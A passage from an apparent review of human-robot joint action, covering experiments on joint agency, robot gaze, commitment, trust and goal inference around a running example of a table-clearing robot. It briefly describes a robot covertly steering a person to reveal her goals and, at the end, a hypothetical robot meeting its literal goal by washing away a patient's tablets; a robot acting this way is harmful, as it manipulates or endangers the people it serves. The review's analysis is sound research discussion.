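Suppose the robot did better than anyone expected, stopping at the guest's plate to ask, "Shouldn't we leave this one? He hasn't eaten." Anyone who had claimed that robots can't question an instruction would have to reconsider. Hakli would not, because the robot would still be a product of engineering. Evans and her colleagues would want to know who had decided that it should ask. Schmidt and Loidolt could accept that the question was good but object that the robot didn't care about the answer.

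The disagreements therefore need different kinds of evidence or argument:

| Disagreement | What it mainly concerns | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether lifting a piano with a robot is a "joint doing" (Miller) or a "minimal joint action" (Strasser) | Words | A choice of terms, since both hold that current robots don't choose their ultimate ends and aren't full moral agents |
| Whether to call a robot a collaborator (Evans and colleagues) | Words, with practical effects | Evidence on whether the word misleads people about whose interests the robot serves |
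| Whether a robot can form expectations about a partner, bargain or reconsider an end | Abilities | Tests of particular robots |
| Whether a robot can owe anything, or be owed anything | Moral standing | Arguments about responsibility and about how much an agent's history matters |
| Whether intending, or sharing an intention, takes experience | Consciousness | An argument that it does, and then some way to tell whether a robot has experience |

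Some disputes belong in more than one row. Miller gives two reasons for his claim that robots can't help decide what a group's end amounts to. The first is that these decisions are too particular to predict from past data, which better robots could disprove. The second is that robots can't recognise moral considerations, which would be harder to test. A robot might always save the late guest's dinner because it recognised that this was considerate, or because people in its training data usually did so.

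## Experiments on how people treat a robot partner

People can treat a robot as a partner whether or not it meets philosophers' conditions for partnership. Psychologists study this by giving people a task to do with a robot, then comparing their judgements, speed and mistakes with those when they work alone or with another person. The results are evidence of how people respond to the robot, not of whether it shared a goal with them. In many of these experiments, the robot followed a script or a person controlled it.

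### The feeling that "we" did it

Two people who move a heavy couch together may each feel both "I moved my end" and "we moved the couch". *The sense of agency in joint action* (Loehr, 2022) treats these as separate levels of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. The sense of joint agency is the feeling that "we", and not only "I", produced an outcome.

Researchers can ask people whether they feel they are acting together with a robot, but participants may be reluctant to say "we" about a machine. Many studies therefore use an indirect measure, intentional binding. When people deliberately do something that has an effect a moment later, they tend to judge the interval between the action and the effect as shorter than it was. Suppose Ana presses a button and hears a tone half a second later. If she estimates the gap at 440 milliseconds, but estimates the same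 gap at 490 when she only listens to two sounds, the binding effect is 50 milliseconds. In an older version of the test, people watch a hand going round a clock face and report where it was when they acted or heard the tone.

Researchers can study joint agency by comparing a person's estimates for her own actions with her estimates for her partner's. If the estimates are similar, the researchers conclude that she feels some control over both her own actions and her partner's. But she could feel this control without feeling that "we" did it, as a puppeteer might with a puppet's movements. The conclusion also depends on finding no difference between the two sets of estimates, and a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference.

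Researchers also disagree about what binding measures when people act alone. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, describe an earlier experiment in which people passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key and perceived the interval before the tone as shorter, even though they hadn't acted. Other experiments, including those in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong and colleagues, 2024), found that binding depends on how likely one event is to have caused the other, not on whether anybody intended it. So a binding effect with a robot may show only that people understood what caused the tone.

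### What people believe about iCub

Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency*, had people do a joint task with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. They presented the robot as either an intentional agent or a mechanical artefact, then measured participants' behaviour and recorded their brains' electrical activity. *Neural markers of self-other integration in joint action*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, gives the behavioural measure as interval estimates.

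Participants showed a sense of joint agency with the "intentional" iCub but not with the "mechanical" one. The brain recordings suggested that this was because people who took the robot to be intentional predicted the effects of its actions about as accurately as those of their own, and because their brains adjusted their response to both in a similar way.

If this result holds up, a company could change how Ana feels about working with her robot by changing the advertising. She might come to feel that they had cleared the table together, even though the robot's goal condition had not changed.

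In a 2026 follow-up, *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency*, Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues asked whether a robot that moved with human timing would be enough to create that sense. Participants did a task with another person and with a robot that another person was controlling. In one session with the robot, the researchers truthfully told participants that a person was controlling it, and in another they said it was pre-programmed.

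People's interval estimates didn't differ between their own actions and their partner's in any session. Two kinds of brain response, one that builds up before a movement and one that follows a sound, also didn't differ. The researchers conclude that human patterns of movement may be enough for joint agency with a robot, whatever people believe about its intentions.

Both findings could be right if either human timing or a belief in the robot's intentions is enough to produce joint agency. But the follow-up had no condition in which joint agency failed to appear, so its measures might have come out the same with any partner, even an iCub that seemed mechanical. The researchers also expected the "pre-programmed" robot to seem less intentional, but didn't try to make it seem so. And when participants knew that somebody was controlling the robot, they may have felt joint agency with that person,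 as Ana might with an operator steering NEO through her kitchen. An exploratory analysis of brain rhythms did suggest one difference, that people may have disengaged from the task earlier with the robot than with a human partner.

Working with a robot can also change what people believe about it. Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues had people track and detect targets with iCub, with each partner in a different role, and asked them about the robot before and after the task. People were more likely to see it as intentional afterwards. If joint agency and perceived intentionality are correlated, either could therefore be causing the other, unless the researchers control what people believe beforehand.

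### Agency over a robot's actions, and less over one's own

Some experiments test whether people feel agency over what a robot does by itself. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency over humanoid robot actions*, participants did the clock version of the binding task alone and with iCub. The binding effect was about as large for iCub's actions as for their own. The degree to which participants attributed intentions to robots, measured beforehand with a questionnaire, predicted the effect.

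The robot's body seems to matter too. In *Intentions with actions*, Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska (2022) compared a robot's physical actions with digital ones. When people judged the time of the action, digital actions produced the reverse of binding. When they judged the time of the outcome, binding appeared only if the action had been physical. So Ana might respond differently to a robot that presses the dishwasher's start button than to one that starts the machine over the home network, even though both have the same goal.

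Roselli and colleagues (2026) found that binding looked similar for people's own actions and for actions they experienced vicariously, but that the two might partly depend on different brain processes. Equal binding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people experience both kinds of action in the same way.

A robot partner can also weaken a person's sense of agency over their own actions. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo et al., 2020), a robot partner reduced it about as much as a human partner did. An air pump that affected the task in the same way didn't reduce it, so interference with the task isn't enough to produce the effect. People seem to have responded to the robot as something that acts, though not necessarily as a partner, since an opponent acts too. The researchers point out that feeling less in control could have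 bad consequences where robots assist with hospital care.

### Sharing a cursor with a person or a computer

Woolford and Suzuki wanted to know whether binding distinguishes a human partner from an artificial one when the two control the same movement. They recruited 46 students, who came in pairs and sat on opposite sides of a dividing screen. Each held a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. Pressing a button set off a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and the student estimated the delay. Each student did 60 trials in each of three ways:

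- alone, with full control of the cursor;
- with a computer, which chose a button at random, moved towards it slightly faster than people usually do, and never switched to the other;
- with the other student, with the cursor halfway between their two positions and the motors pulling each hand towards it.

The researchers left out five students whose estimates didn't reliably track the real delays. The other 41 gave these average estimates, in milliseconds:

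| Real delay | Alone | With the computer | With the other student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 314 | 341 | 387 |
| 500 | 489 | 491 | 507 |
| 700 | 682 | 632 | 661 |

Before the experiment, Woolford and Suzuki registered a prediction that the estimates would be shortest alone and longest with the computer. Averaged over the three delays, the estimates were 495 alone, 488 with the computer and 518 with the other student, but the differences weren't statistically significant. With either partner, the students' estimates moved towards the middle of the range, which suggests that they were less sure how long the delay had been. The researchers based the number of participants on a pilot study with 12 people, and 41 may be too few to reveal a small difference.

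When the students worked with each other, binding was stronger in those who felt that they were intentionally pressing the button. The students rated this feeling at the end, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.6 for working alone and −2.2 for working with the computer. For working with a human partner, 22 of the 41 agreed that they had felt it and 19 disagreed.

Recordings of their movements helped to explain the split. Nobody had told the students how to resolve a disagreement over which button to press, but in 17 of the 22 pairs in this analysis, one partner started the movement more consistently than chance would easily explain. Partners who led, and so had more control, showed stronger binding than those who followed. This analysis was exploratory, and only 15 pairs were informative about whether the leader also reported more agency. But the result goes against treating binding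 as a measure of a "we" feeling that partners share.

According to the paper's title, binding doesn't reflect these dynamics when the partner is a computer. The experiment couldn't really test that, because there was almost no variation to study. The computer always led, and all but two students said they hadn't felt they were intentionally pressing the button. No students led the computer, so the researchers couldn't compare leaders with followers. Similarly, if Ana carried a tray with a robot that always chose the route, we could infer little from her lack of joint agency about how she would feel with a robot that sometimes gave way.

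An earlier experiment by Grynszpan and colleagues, which Woolford and Suzuki discuss, used a robotic partner that could yield to a person who pushed hard enough. Participants believed that they were working with a human, but their binding was still weaker than with a real human partner. The 2026 study didn't reproduce this human advantage, though it was not a direct replication because it used different equipment and comparison conditions. Woolford and Suzuki suggest that the timing of a partner that sometimes yields is harder to predict. If they are right, a rigid robot could produce stronger binding than one that yields, just because its timing is more regular.

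### A robot in the next seat

In the joint Simon task, a partner's key affects how fast people press their own. A robot might have this effect just by being conspicuous, as a waving toy cat can. In a 2012 version of the task, Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by changing what people believed about a robot while keeping its movements the same.

*The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality, of the alternative action* describes the two conditions. In one, participants believed a neural network inside the robot decided when to respond, based on what the robot's cameras recorded. In the other, they believed the computer presenting the pictures was sending the robot a fixed sequence of signals. In both, they saw the robot's finger press the key. The joint Simon effect appeared only when they believed the robot was deciding for itself.

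A simple version of the rival explanation can't account for this, because the robot was equally conspicuous in both conditions. If a toy cat's waving paw can have an effect, it is also odd that a pressing finger had none when people thought a computer controlled it. People may have paid less attention to a robot they took to be a puppet, or the two versions of the task may measure slightly different things.

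The result doesn't establish that participants needed to see intentions in the robot. Those who believed an outside computer caused the key press might have disregarded the robot because it didn't seem to be deciding anything itself, whether or not they thought a decision required intentions. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling people that the fixed sequence was running on a computer inside the robot. The answer might matter for home robots whose software runs partly in a distant data centre, if their owners know this.

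### When people use a robot's gaze

People working together often look at what they are about to pick up, and their partners use this to predict what they will do. *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action with humanoid robots* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026) tested when people use a robot's gaze this way.

In the first experiment, 49 people sat opposite iCub and sorted blue and yellow cubes into two containers. Each container had a two-coloured bar beside it, and each cube belonged on the side where the bar had more of the cube's colour. Before a person could move the cube, iCub turned its head and eyes towards one side. It indicated the correct side 80% of the time for 24 participants and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the other 25.

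When the bars were easy to tell apart, the robot's gaze made no clear difference. On hard trials, people with the reliable robot made mistakes 16% of the time when it looked the right way and 31% when it looked the wrong way. With the unreliable robot, the figures were 20% and 22%. People evidently relied on the robot when they were unsure and it had usually been right.

People paired with the reliable robot gained little from its guidance. Since the robot was right four times in five, their overall error rate on hard trials works out at about 19%, compared with 21% for the group with the useless guide. The two groups differed significantly only when the robot was wrong, so the experiment is better evidence that a reliable robot can mislead people than that it helps them.

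It also does not show that they treated iCub as a partner, since a driver also relies more on a navigation system that has usually been right, especially in an unfamiliar town. An earlier experiment with a similar sorting task is more relevant to shared goals. Perez-Osorio and colleagues reported that people relied more on the robot's signals when the two scored as a team than when each person scored alone. The shared score may have made them think of the robot as working towards the same result, but they could have followed it for other reasons, such as wanting to play along with the team game.

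The second experiment tested whether gaze has more influence when it fits what somebody is trying to do. Thirty-nine people stood in front of iCub with two bottles on the table between them. A loudspeaker played a phrase such as "something to drink", and projected colours then showed which bottle held juice and which held fabric softener. After iCub looked at one bottle, a letter flashed beneath either that bottle or the other, and the participant had to identify the letter. The robot's gaze didn't predict where the letter would appear.

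When iCub looked at the bottle that fitted the phrase, people took 424 milliseconds to identify a letter there and 466 to identify one on the other side. When it looked at the wrong bottle, the advantage disappeared (463 and 448 milliseconds). Participants mostly kept their eyes on the robot's face, as instructed, so they had mainly shifted their attention rather than their gaze. The design can't show whether they ignored a glance at the wrong bottle or followed it and were then drawn back to the right one.

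Perez-Osorio and colleagues write of "shared goals" in discussing this result, but they also say that the match between gaze and goal isn't an inference about whether the robot and the participant have a common intention. The second description is more accurate because the goal came from a loudspeaker, the researchers had scripted the robot's gaze, and iCub then handed over the wrong bottle about half the time.

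The finding is a problem for a robot that signals its next move by looking at an object. Ana doesn't regard the late guest's plate as part of the job. If people respond to plates as they did to bottles, she would be less likely to notice the robot looking at that plate than at a dirty one, so the glance would give her the least warning about the one plate she wants the robot to leave alone.

### Feeling committed to a robot

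A person can feel bound to a partner without having promised anything. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) illustrates this with Polly and Pam, two factory workers who always smoke together during their afternoon break. One day Polly doesn't turn up. They had no agreement, but Polly may feel she owes Pam an explanation. She will probably feel this more strongly after two or three years of shared breaks than after two or three weeks. She may also feel it more strongly if Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to meet her.

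Michael and Salice describe a sense of commitment in terms of two people, the first of whom wants an outcome and needs the second to contribute to it. The first person senses that the second is committed to the extent that she expects his contribution because she wants the outcome and needs his help. The second person feels committed to the extent that her expectation motivates him. Either person can have a sense of commitment when the other doesn't.

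With a person and a robot, this gives four possibilities:

- The person feels committed to the robot. She might take her pills because she has told a robot nurse that she would.
- The person feels that the robot is committed to her, which could make her more willing to rely on it in a rescue operation, for example.
- The robot registers what the person expects and acts partly for that reason.
- The robot expects a contribution from the person, and can prompt her for it.

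Michael and Salice anticipate the objection that robots can't commit. To keep a commitment, an agent has to resist tempting alternatives, but a robot always takes the option its program ranks highest. An engineer could program the robot to rank doing what it said it would do highly, but then it might seem to act because of its programming and not because of the commitment. They leave this question open and aim for robots that people tend to treat as committed, whatever those people would say if asked whether a robot can commit.

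They think this is realistic because people already respond this way to things that they don't believe have made a commitment. In one example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, and his dog Woofer bounds over. Sam hadn't planned to play, but he now feels he ought to throw it. In another, Frank's phone runs out of battery just when he needs the address of a party, and he gets angry as if the phone had betrayed him. Frank's case supports their proposal, but if people can feel let down by a phone, Ana's feeling let down by her robot wouldn't be good evidence that it had been her partner.

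Michael and Salice suggest several ways to strengthen the feeling. A robot could express frustration when a joint effort fails, but its body may not be able to make expressions that people recognise, and a face that looks almost human can disturb them. Posture or tone of voice might work better. A robot could also make eye contact, which helps people cooperate. In one experiment, four-year-olds were far more likely to try for a large prize that needed two players if they had made eye contact with the other player. Some robots can't easily make eye contact, but young children have followed the "gaze" of faceless objects that responded to what the children did.

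A robot could also build a reputation for doing its part, which people could spread by telling others. Michael and Salice cite research in which gossip influenced people even when they could have checked the facts themselves. This gives designers an opportunity but also a reason for caution, because a good reputation could persist after a software update made the robot less reliable.

Close coordination may also help. Michael and colleagues compared two people who cleared a pile of sand by passing buckets to each other with two who worked side by side, and found evidence of a stronger sense of commitment when the buckets were passed. Ana could try this by handing dishes to the robot at the dishwasher instead of each carrying their own. Mutual support is probably the hardest feature to build, because the robot would have to detect when its partner needed extra help and change its plan to provide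 it.

The case of Pam's stairs suggests that people should be more willing to persist at a dull task if their robot partner seems to have put effort into it. Longer persistence would show that the appearance of effort had influenced them, but not that anything had been an effort for the robot. On its own, it also wouldn't establish that people felt they owed the robot anything, since they might have taken its apparent effort as a sign that the task was worth doing.

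Most of the evidence about robot partners comes from people's first hours with one. The gaze experiments took 45 and 90 minutes, and the cursor experiment about an hour. Belhassein, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing joint action challenges in HRI*, warn that novelty can distort people's reactions to robots, and that people who have never met one may get their expectations from popular culture. Such people might treat a robot as a partner at first and stop once they learned what it could do. Michael and Salice's example of the smokers suggests that familiarity could have the opposite effect, because a routine can create a sense of commitment where there was none. Researchers would have to follow the same households for months to find out which happens to someone like Ana.

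## Measurements of trust and performance when robots infer or state goals

Ana can rely on her robot as she relies on a shelf, without trusting it as a partner. On many accounts, including the philosopher Katherine Hawley's, trusting someone to do something involves expecting them to keep a commitment to do it. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) describes two flatmates, John and Bob, who agree to clean their living room. Each intends to do his share and trusts the other to do the same.

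The difference between trusting a partner and relying on a machine matters when something unexpected happens. If Bob needs help with the windows and it would take John an hour, John may decide that he can't spare the time. Cila thinks John must at least consider the request, so Bob could still trust him after a refusal, whereas a vacuum cleaner that doesn't start has simply failed. Conversely, if Ana's robot puts every dish in the dishwasher, including the late guest's plate, it has worked as it always does. Ana was right to rely on it, but she might still feel let down if she had trusted it as a partner.

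Questionnaires often blur this distinction. A commonly used one, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has people rate statements about a system's reliability alongside statements about its integrity and their suspicion of its intent. A newer one, Malle and Ullman's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, separates trust in a robot's capacity from moral trust, such as trust in its sincerity, and lets people answer that a word doesn't fit a robot. The moral part comes closer to trust in a partner, but somebody could call a robot sincere without thinking it has committed itself to anything.

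In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) had 364 people rate a robot on 16 words associated with trust or mistrust in machines. The ratings fell into three groups: competence, honesty and loyalty, and falsity. "Reliable" was in the competence group, but "unreliable" was grouped with words like "deceptive". So a low rating for reliability could mean that a person expects the robot to break down or thinks it misleads people.

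### Robots that say what they are doing

Cameron and colleagues studied how a robot should ask for help. Their robot guide leads visitors to a laboratory but can't press the buttons in the lift. Each participant watched one of four 90-second videos, in which the robot stated its intentions ("Please follow me to get to the robot labs"), its limitations ("I can't quite reach the buttons"), both or neither.

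Neither stating intentions nor stating limitations significantly changed people's trust in the robot's competence or honesty. But people who heard the limitations liked the robot more, were clearer about what they were supposed to do, and were more willing to use it. People who heard intentions without limitations were slightly less clear about what to do than those who heard plain requests, possibly because a robot that only names its destination doesn't explain why it needs a person to press a button. All four videos ended with the robot reaching the laboratory, so everyone saw it succeed, and stating its goal may have added little.

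A robot can also show people what goal it has inferred for them. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this with a computer game and 279 people. The player walks to one of four numbered stations, and a software agent must infer which one, fetch the right tool and bring it there. Whenever the player moves away from a station, the agent cuts that station's probability to a twentieth and rescales the rest. It commits to a station once that station's probability passes 95%. One group of players could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third couldn't see them.

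Seeing the agent's guesses didn't help teams finish in fewer steps or less time, and it made no significant difference to satisfaction. According to the paper's title, sharing these beliefs nevertheless boosts the perception of collaboration, and the evidence for this comes from players' written comments. For example, 36% of players who couldn't see the guesses said the agent confused them, and 49% of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. These themes, which ChatGPT identified and one of the researchers checked, are weaker evidence than a difference in ratings would be. The paper also concludes that goal-sharing fosters trust, but none of the questionnaires it lists was a trust scale.

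The agent inferred goals in the same way for all three groups, so the experiment tested only the display, not the inference. The display may have added little because players could already watch the agent move. Ana would probably benefit more from a display, because if her robot showed "clearing: everything" on a screen, she could correct it before it reached the guest's plate.

Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which communicating intentions did raise trust, one with a robot and one with software agents. Neither found a significant improvement in performance. In another study, people felt interrupted by a robot that asked about their intentions, but their measured performance didn't suffer. More trust without better performance can be justified if people trusted the robot too little to begin with. To tell whether they did, researchers would have to compare people's trust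 with how well the robot performed.

### A robot that misreads a reaching hand

Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, studied ten people putting electrical connectors together with a robot arm. The person lined up the two halves and the arm pushed them together. The researchers added small random errors to where the arm pushed, so some connectors didn't close, and the arm couldn't detect this. Each person worked with four versions of the robot, six times each:

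- **Autonomous:** the arm worked out which connector the person had just lined up and pushed it, but nobody could correct a failed push.
- **Hand-guided:** the arm moved only when the person pulled it into place.
- **Tracking:** the arm worked autonomously, but if it inferred that the person was reaching for it to fix a failure, it moved towards her hand so that she could guide it.
- **Self-correcting:** as above, but while approaching, the arm kept checking whether the hand was really heading for it, and went back to work if not.

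Participants rated each version from 1 to 5. For fatigue, lower is better.

| Version | Average time | Trust | Perceived safety | Physical fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 103 seconds | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Hand-guided | 64 seconds | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Tracking | 171 seconds | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Self-correcting | 167 seconds | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The self-correcting robot had the highest average trust score, but the paper reports a significant advantage only over the autonomous version. That version also inferred what people were doing, but it left nearly two failed connectors per round that nobody could repair. Huang and colleagues attribute the extra trust to the chance to fix failures. So the result doesn't show that people trust a robot more because it tracks their intentions.

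People felt less safe with the two robots that switched between avoiding and approaching them than with the hand-guided robot, but the difference was significant only for the tracking robot. One participant described an "unsafe situation" in which the tracking robot came towards them when they hadn't intended to cooperate. This could easily happen at Ana's table if she reached past the gripper for a glass and the robot interpreted her movement as a request for help.

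The tracking robot misread people in 21 of 59 rounds, and the self-correcting robot did so in 33 of 57. The self-correcting robot still had the highest trust rating, and it noticed its mistakes and backed off. That seems a reasonable basis for trust, since a partner who quickly corrects a misunderstanding may be easier to work with than one who seldom misunderstands but carries on regardless. The study had ten participants, so this is only a suggestion.

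### Asking, and arranging for an answer

A robot can sometimes avoid misreading a person's goal by asking, but every question interrupts someone. BALI, the cooking assistant described earlier, asked when it was uncertain enough about the person's goal, even if the answer would not change what it did next. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule for search-and-rescue drones, which ask only about things that could change their route.

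The drone's software first lists the routes that would be best under different assumptions about which obstacles are passable. It then works out the cheapest order in which to ask about them. Suppose Ana's robot can take a short route to the kitchen only if it may both move a chair and roll over a rug. It puts the chance of a yes at 0.2 for the chair and 0.8 for the rug. Each interruption costs 3 points, plus 1 for each thing it asks about. The average costs are:

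- both at once: 3 + 2 = 5
- the chair first, then the rug if the chair is fine: 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8
- the rug first, then the chair if the rug is fine: 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2

The robot should ask about the chair first, because the answer is likely to be no, and a no would make the other question unnecessary. The drone in Fang and colleagues' own example likewise asks about a fire before a net, and never asks about a box that isn't on any candidate route.

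This method cut interaction cost by 51.9% compared with other methods, and the drone still completed every task. That cost is a formula for how much the drone asks and doesn't measure how annoyed people were. The method also applies only to things the software has marked as uncertain, so the robot wouldn't ask about the guest's plate if it looked like any other.

Fang and colleagues also tested a mode without conversation, in which the drone infers where a person is heading from her position and direction. It predicted her target correctly 74.3% of the time, and the team finished 25.4% faster than with the comparison methods. The drone joins her only for tasks that need both of them, and goes elsewhere if one could do the job alone. The researchers tested the planning in simulation before putting it on real drones.

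*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns a person's goal without asking. It looks for situations in which people with different goals would act differently, and steers the person towards one. For example, if a cook could be making either a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the ingredients that both need and leaves the kale for her to add. She then reveals her goal by putting the kale in the salad bowl or the stew pan. The fetched ingredients are useful either way, so the robot learns her goal without wasting much effort.

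In simulations with 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this method added only 0.7 unnecessary steps, compared with between 7 and 11 for the other methods. The researchers also tried it twice on a real robot arm, with one of them as the cook. It took one unnecessary step on a smoothie and three on a parfait, compared with seven to ten for the alternatives. Two sessions with a researcher who knew the system show that it runs on a robot, but not how other people would react to it.

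The robot could apply this method to the late guest by starting with the plates that Ana would want cleared in any case and leaving the doubtful one until last. By then she would have either taken it or clearly left it. As with other goal inference, this works only if "leave one place" is among the goals the robot considers. The method also assumes that the person doesn't change her goal partway through.

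Ana might not like being steered if she found out, and the cooking tests measured steps and correct guesses, not trust. Ghose and colleagues used the same idea in a game of hide-and-seek, where it helped a robot catch a hiding player sooner. A robot that can infer someone's goal can therefore use that skill to thwart her. If Ana's robot is good at guessing what she wants, she has reason to expect that it can help, but she needs other evidence that it is working towards the same outcome.

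### High scores without much cooperation

Biswas, Palod and colleagues argue in *Who is Helping Whom?* (AAAI, 2026) that a team's score can be a misleading measure of how well its members work together. They use a distinction that Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati drew in 2016 between tasks that require cooperation, because no member can complete them alone, and tasks that merely allow it. In the second kind, such as clearing a table, one member can do everything while the rest stand idle.

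The researchers paired people with four software agents in a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make onion soup. In one kitchen, the cooks had to pass things to each other across a counter. In the other, either could make soup alone, though passing onions over the counter could save time. Besides the score, the researchers counted how often one player's action enabled the other's, such as putting down an onion that the other then picked up. A hand-off counted as constructive only if the object ended up in a finished soup and wasn't just passed back and forth.

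Teams with more constructive hand-offs scored higher in the kitchen that required cooperation (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation was only 0.19 in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Playing with people, one agent, COLE, averaged 76 points and about two constructive hand-offs per game when cooperation was optional, compared with 57 points and about eleven hand-offs when it was required. In the optional kitchen, people often put something on the counter for their partner, but the four agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of these offers. People may have compensated by doing more themselves, which would keep the score up.

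The task itself partly produces the strong correlation in the first kitchen, since nobody there can serve a soup without passing something. Calling every ignored onion a failure to cooperate is also too harsh, because a player with a better way to make soup may be right to leave it. And the count doesn't depend on intentions, so an agent that picks up an onion only because it is nearest gets the same credit as one that recognises its partner's plan.

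Even so, counting hand-offs gives information that a score doesn't. If somebody rated Ana and her robot by how quickly they cleared the table, the robot would do well even if it ignored her. An observer who also counted hand-offs would notice if she kept holding out dishes and the robot kept walking past. In early tests, Biswas and colleagues trained agents with rewards for constructive hand-offs as well as for soup. The agents made more of these hand-offs, and their scores stayed about the same.

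People seem to dislike working with an agent that ignores them, even when the team does well. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people catch moving targets on a screen with one of five software agents. One agent ignored what the person was doing. It produced the best team score when targets were scarce and close to the best when they were plentiful, but people chose it over another agent only 20% to 23% of the time. A different agent usually left alone the targets the person was likely to want. Its team scores were nearly the same, and people chose it in more than 60% of comparisons.

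Neither people's scores nor the agents' scores predicted which agent people preferred. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that took fewer of the targets people were chasing. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully. Preferring an agent isn't the same as trusting it, because someone could well trust the selfish agent to score highly and still not want to play with it.

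### When people trust a robot too much

People overtrust a robot when they expect more of it than it can do. The best-known demonstration is Robinette and colleagues' 2016 experiment, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot, although they could have left the way they came in. They may have assumed that a robot made for emergencies would lead them to an exit they didn't know about. The result shows how far people may rely on a robot under pressure, but the participants could have followed it without thinking that it shared their goal of getting out.

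Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, come closer to that question. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a coded message. A hidden operator controlled the dog, which found useful cubes for half of the students and made frequent mistakes for the others. Independently of its performance, the dog was either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the student around, danced when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the student found a useless one. The inattentive dog kept its distance and didn't react.

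The researchers measured cognitive trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and can do its task accurately. They distinguish this from affective trust, which involves emotional closeness and the sense that the robot cares. Students trusted an inattentive robot dog much less when it searched badly than when it searched well, but they trusted an attentive one about equally in both cases. Acting as if it cared about the search seems to have made up for the dog's poor performance.

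Students may have had good reason to trust the attentive dog. It reacted correctly to the cubes they found, so it appeared to recognize the useful ones, and a student could reasonably take that as evidence of competence even if the dog's own searches went wrong. An experimenter could test this explanation by having the dog follow people but dance at random. The students also only reported their trust, and being wrong would have had little consequence for them.

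People don't overtrust robots in every situation. Manor and colleagues cite research in which early mistakes led to a lasting fall in trust, and a study in which trust fell more sharply when a good robot became unreliable than when a robot had been poor all along. Hancock and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis found that trust was most strongly associated with the robot's characteristics, particularly its performance. Their 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, also found significant predictors relating to the person and the situation. But a factor can predict trust without making it more accurate, as a friendly manner would if it raised trust in good and bad robots alike.

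### More trust, or more accurate trust?

Trust is accurate if people trust good robots more than bad ones, and by about the right amount. Testing whether apparent goal sharing makes trust more accurate requires varying both how far the robot seems to share a person's goal and how well it does its job. Of the studies here, only Manor and colleagues' comes close. The difference in trust between the good and the bad robot shrank when the robot seemed to care, because this behaviour raised trust in the bad one. This is only one experiment, with students and a remote-controlled robot dog, but it suggests that seeming to care raises trust without making it more accurate.

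The other studies don't settle the question, and several didn't involve a robot that anybody met.

| Study | Robot or software | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues | **Physical robot** | Whether people followed it in an apparent emergency |
| Manor and colleagues | **Physical robot**, remotely controlled | Reported trust in the robot's ability |
| Huang and colleagues | **Physical robot** | Time, force, and ratings including trust and safety |
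| Fang and colleagues | Simulated and **physical** drones | Cost of interaction, success and time |
| Ghose and colleagues | Simulation, plus two sessions with a **physical robot** and a researcher | Correct guesses and unnecessary steps |
| Cameron and colleagues | Videos of a robot | Liking, trust, clarity and willingness to use it |
| Amitai and colleagues | Software | Steps, time, satisfaction, mental load and comments |
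| Biswas and colleagues | Software | Score and hand-offs |
| Mayer and colleagues | Software | Score, ratings and choice of partner |

What a robot reveals probably matters. A dance or a nod suggests that the robot is on Ana's side, but she can't check it against anything. If the robot says "I'm going to clear every plate," she can see that it is wrong. Such statements could make trust more accurate, because a robot that often misunderstood her would expose its mistakes. One could test this by giving people a robot that infers goals either well or badly, and having each robot announce its guesses to only half of its users. If the announcements make trust more accurate, they should widen the gap in trust between the two robots. If they raise trust in both equally, people are responding to the announcements regardless of whether they are right.

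## Safety rules, accident records and robots in use

If Ana's robot puts the late guest's plate in the dishwasher, she can lay another place and apologise. The same kind of mistake could injure someone if the robot were handling a knife or medicine, or were strong enough to lift a person. Safety engineers mostly protect people by limiting how robots move, which doesn't require a robot to know what anybody wants. These limits protect against only some of the harm a robot could cause when its goal differs from a person's.

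### Four ways a gap can cause harm

A robot can satisfy its goal condition and still defeat the purpose of the task. Suppose Ana's father has left his evening tablets in a saucer beside his glass. A robot whose goal condition is "no dishes on the table" takes the saucer to the kitchen and washes it with the tablets still in it. The robot moves slowly and touches nobody, but Ana's father misses a dose.

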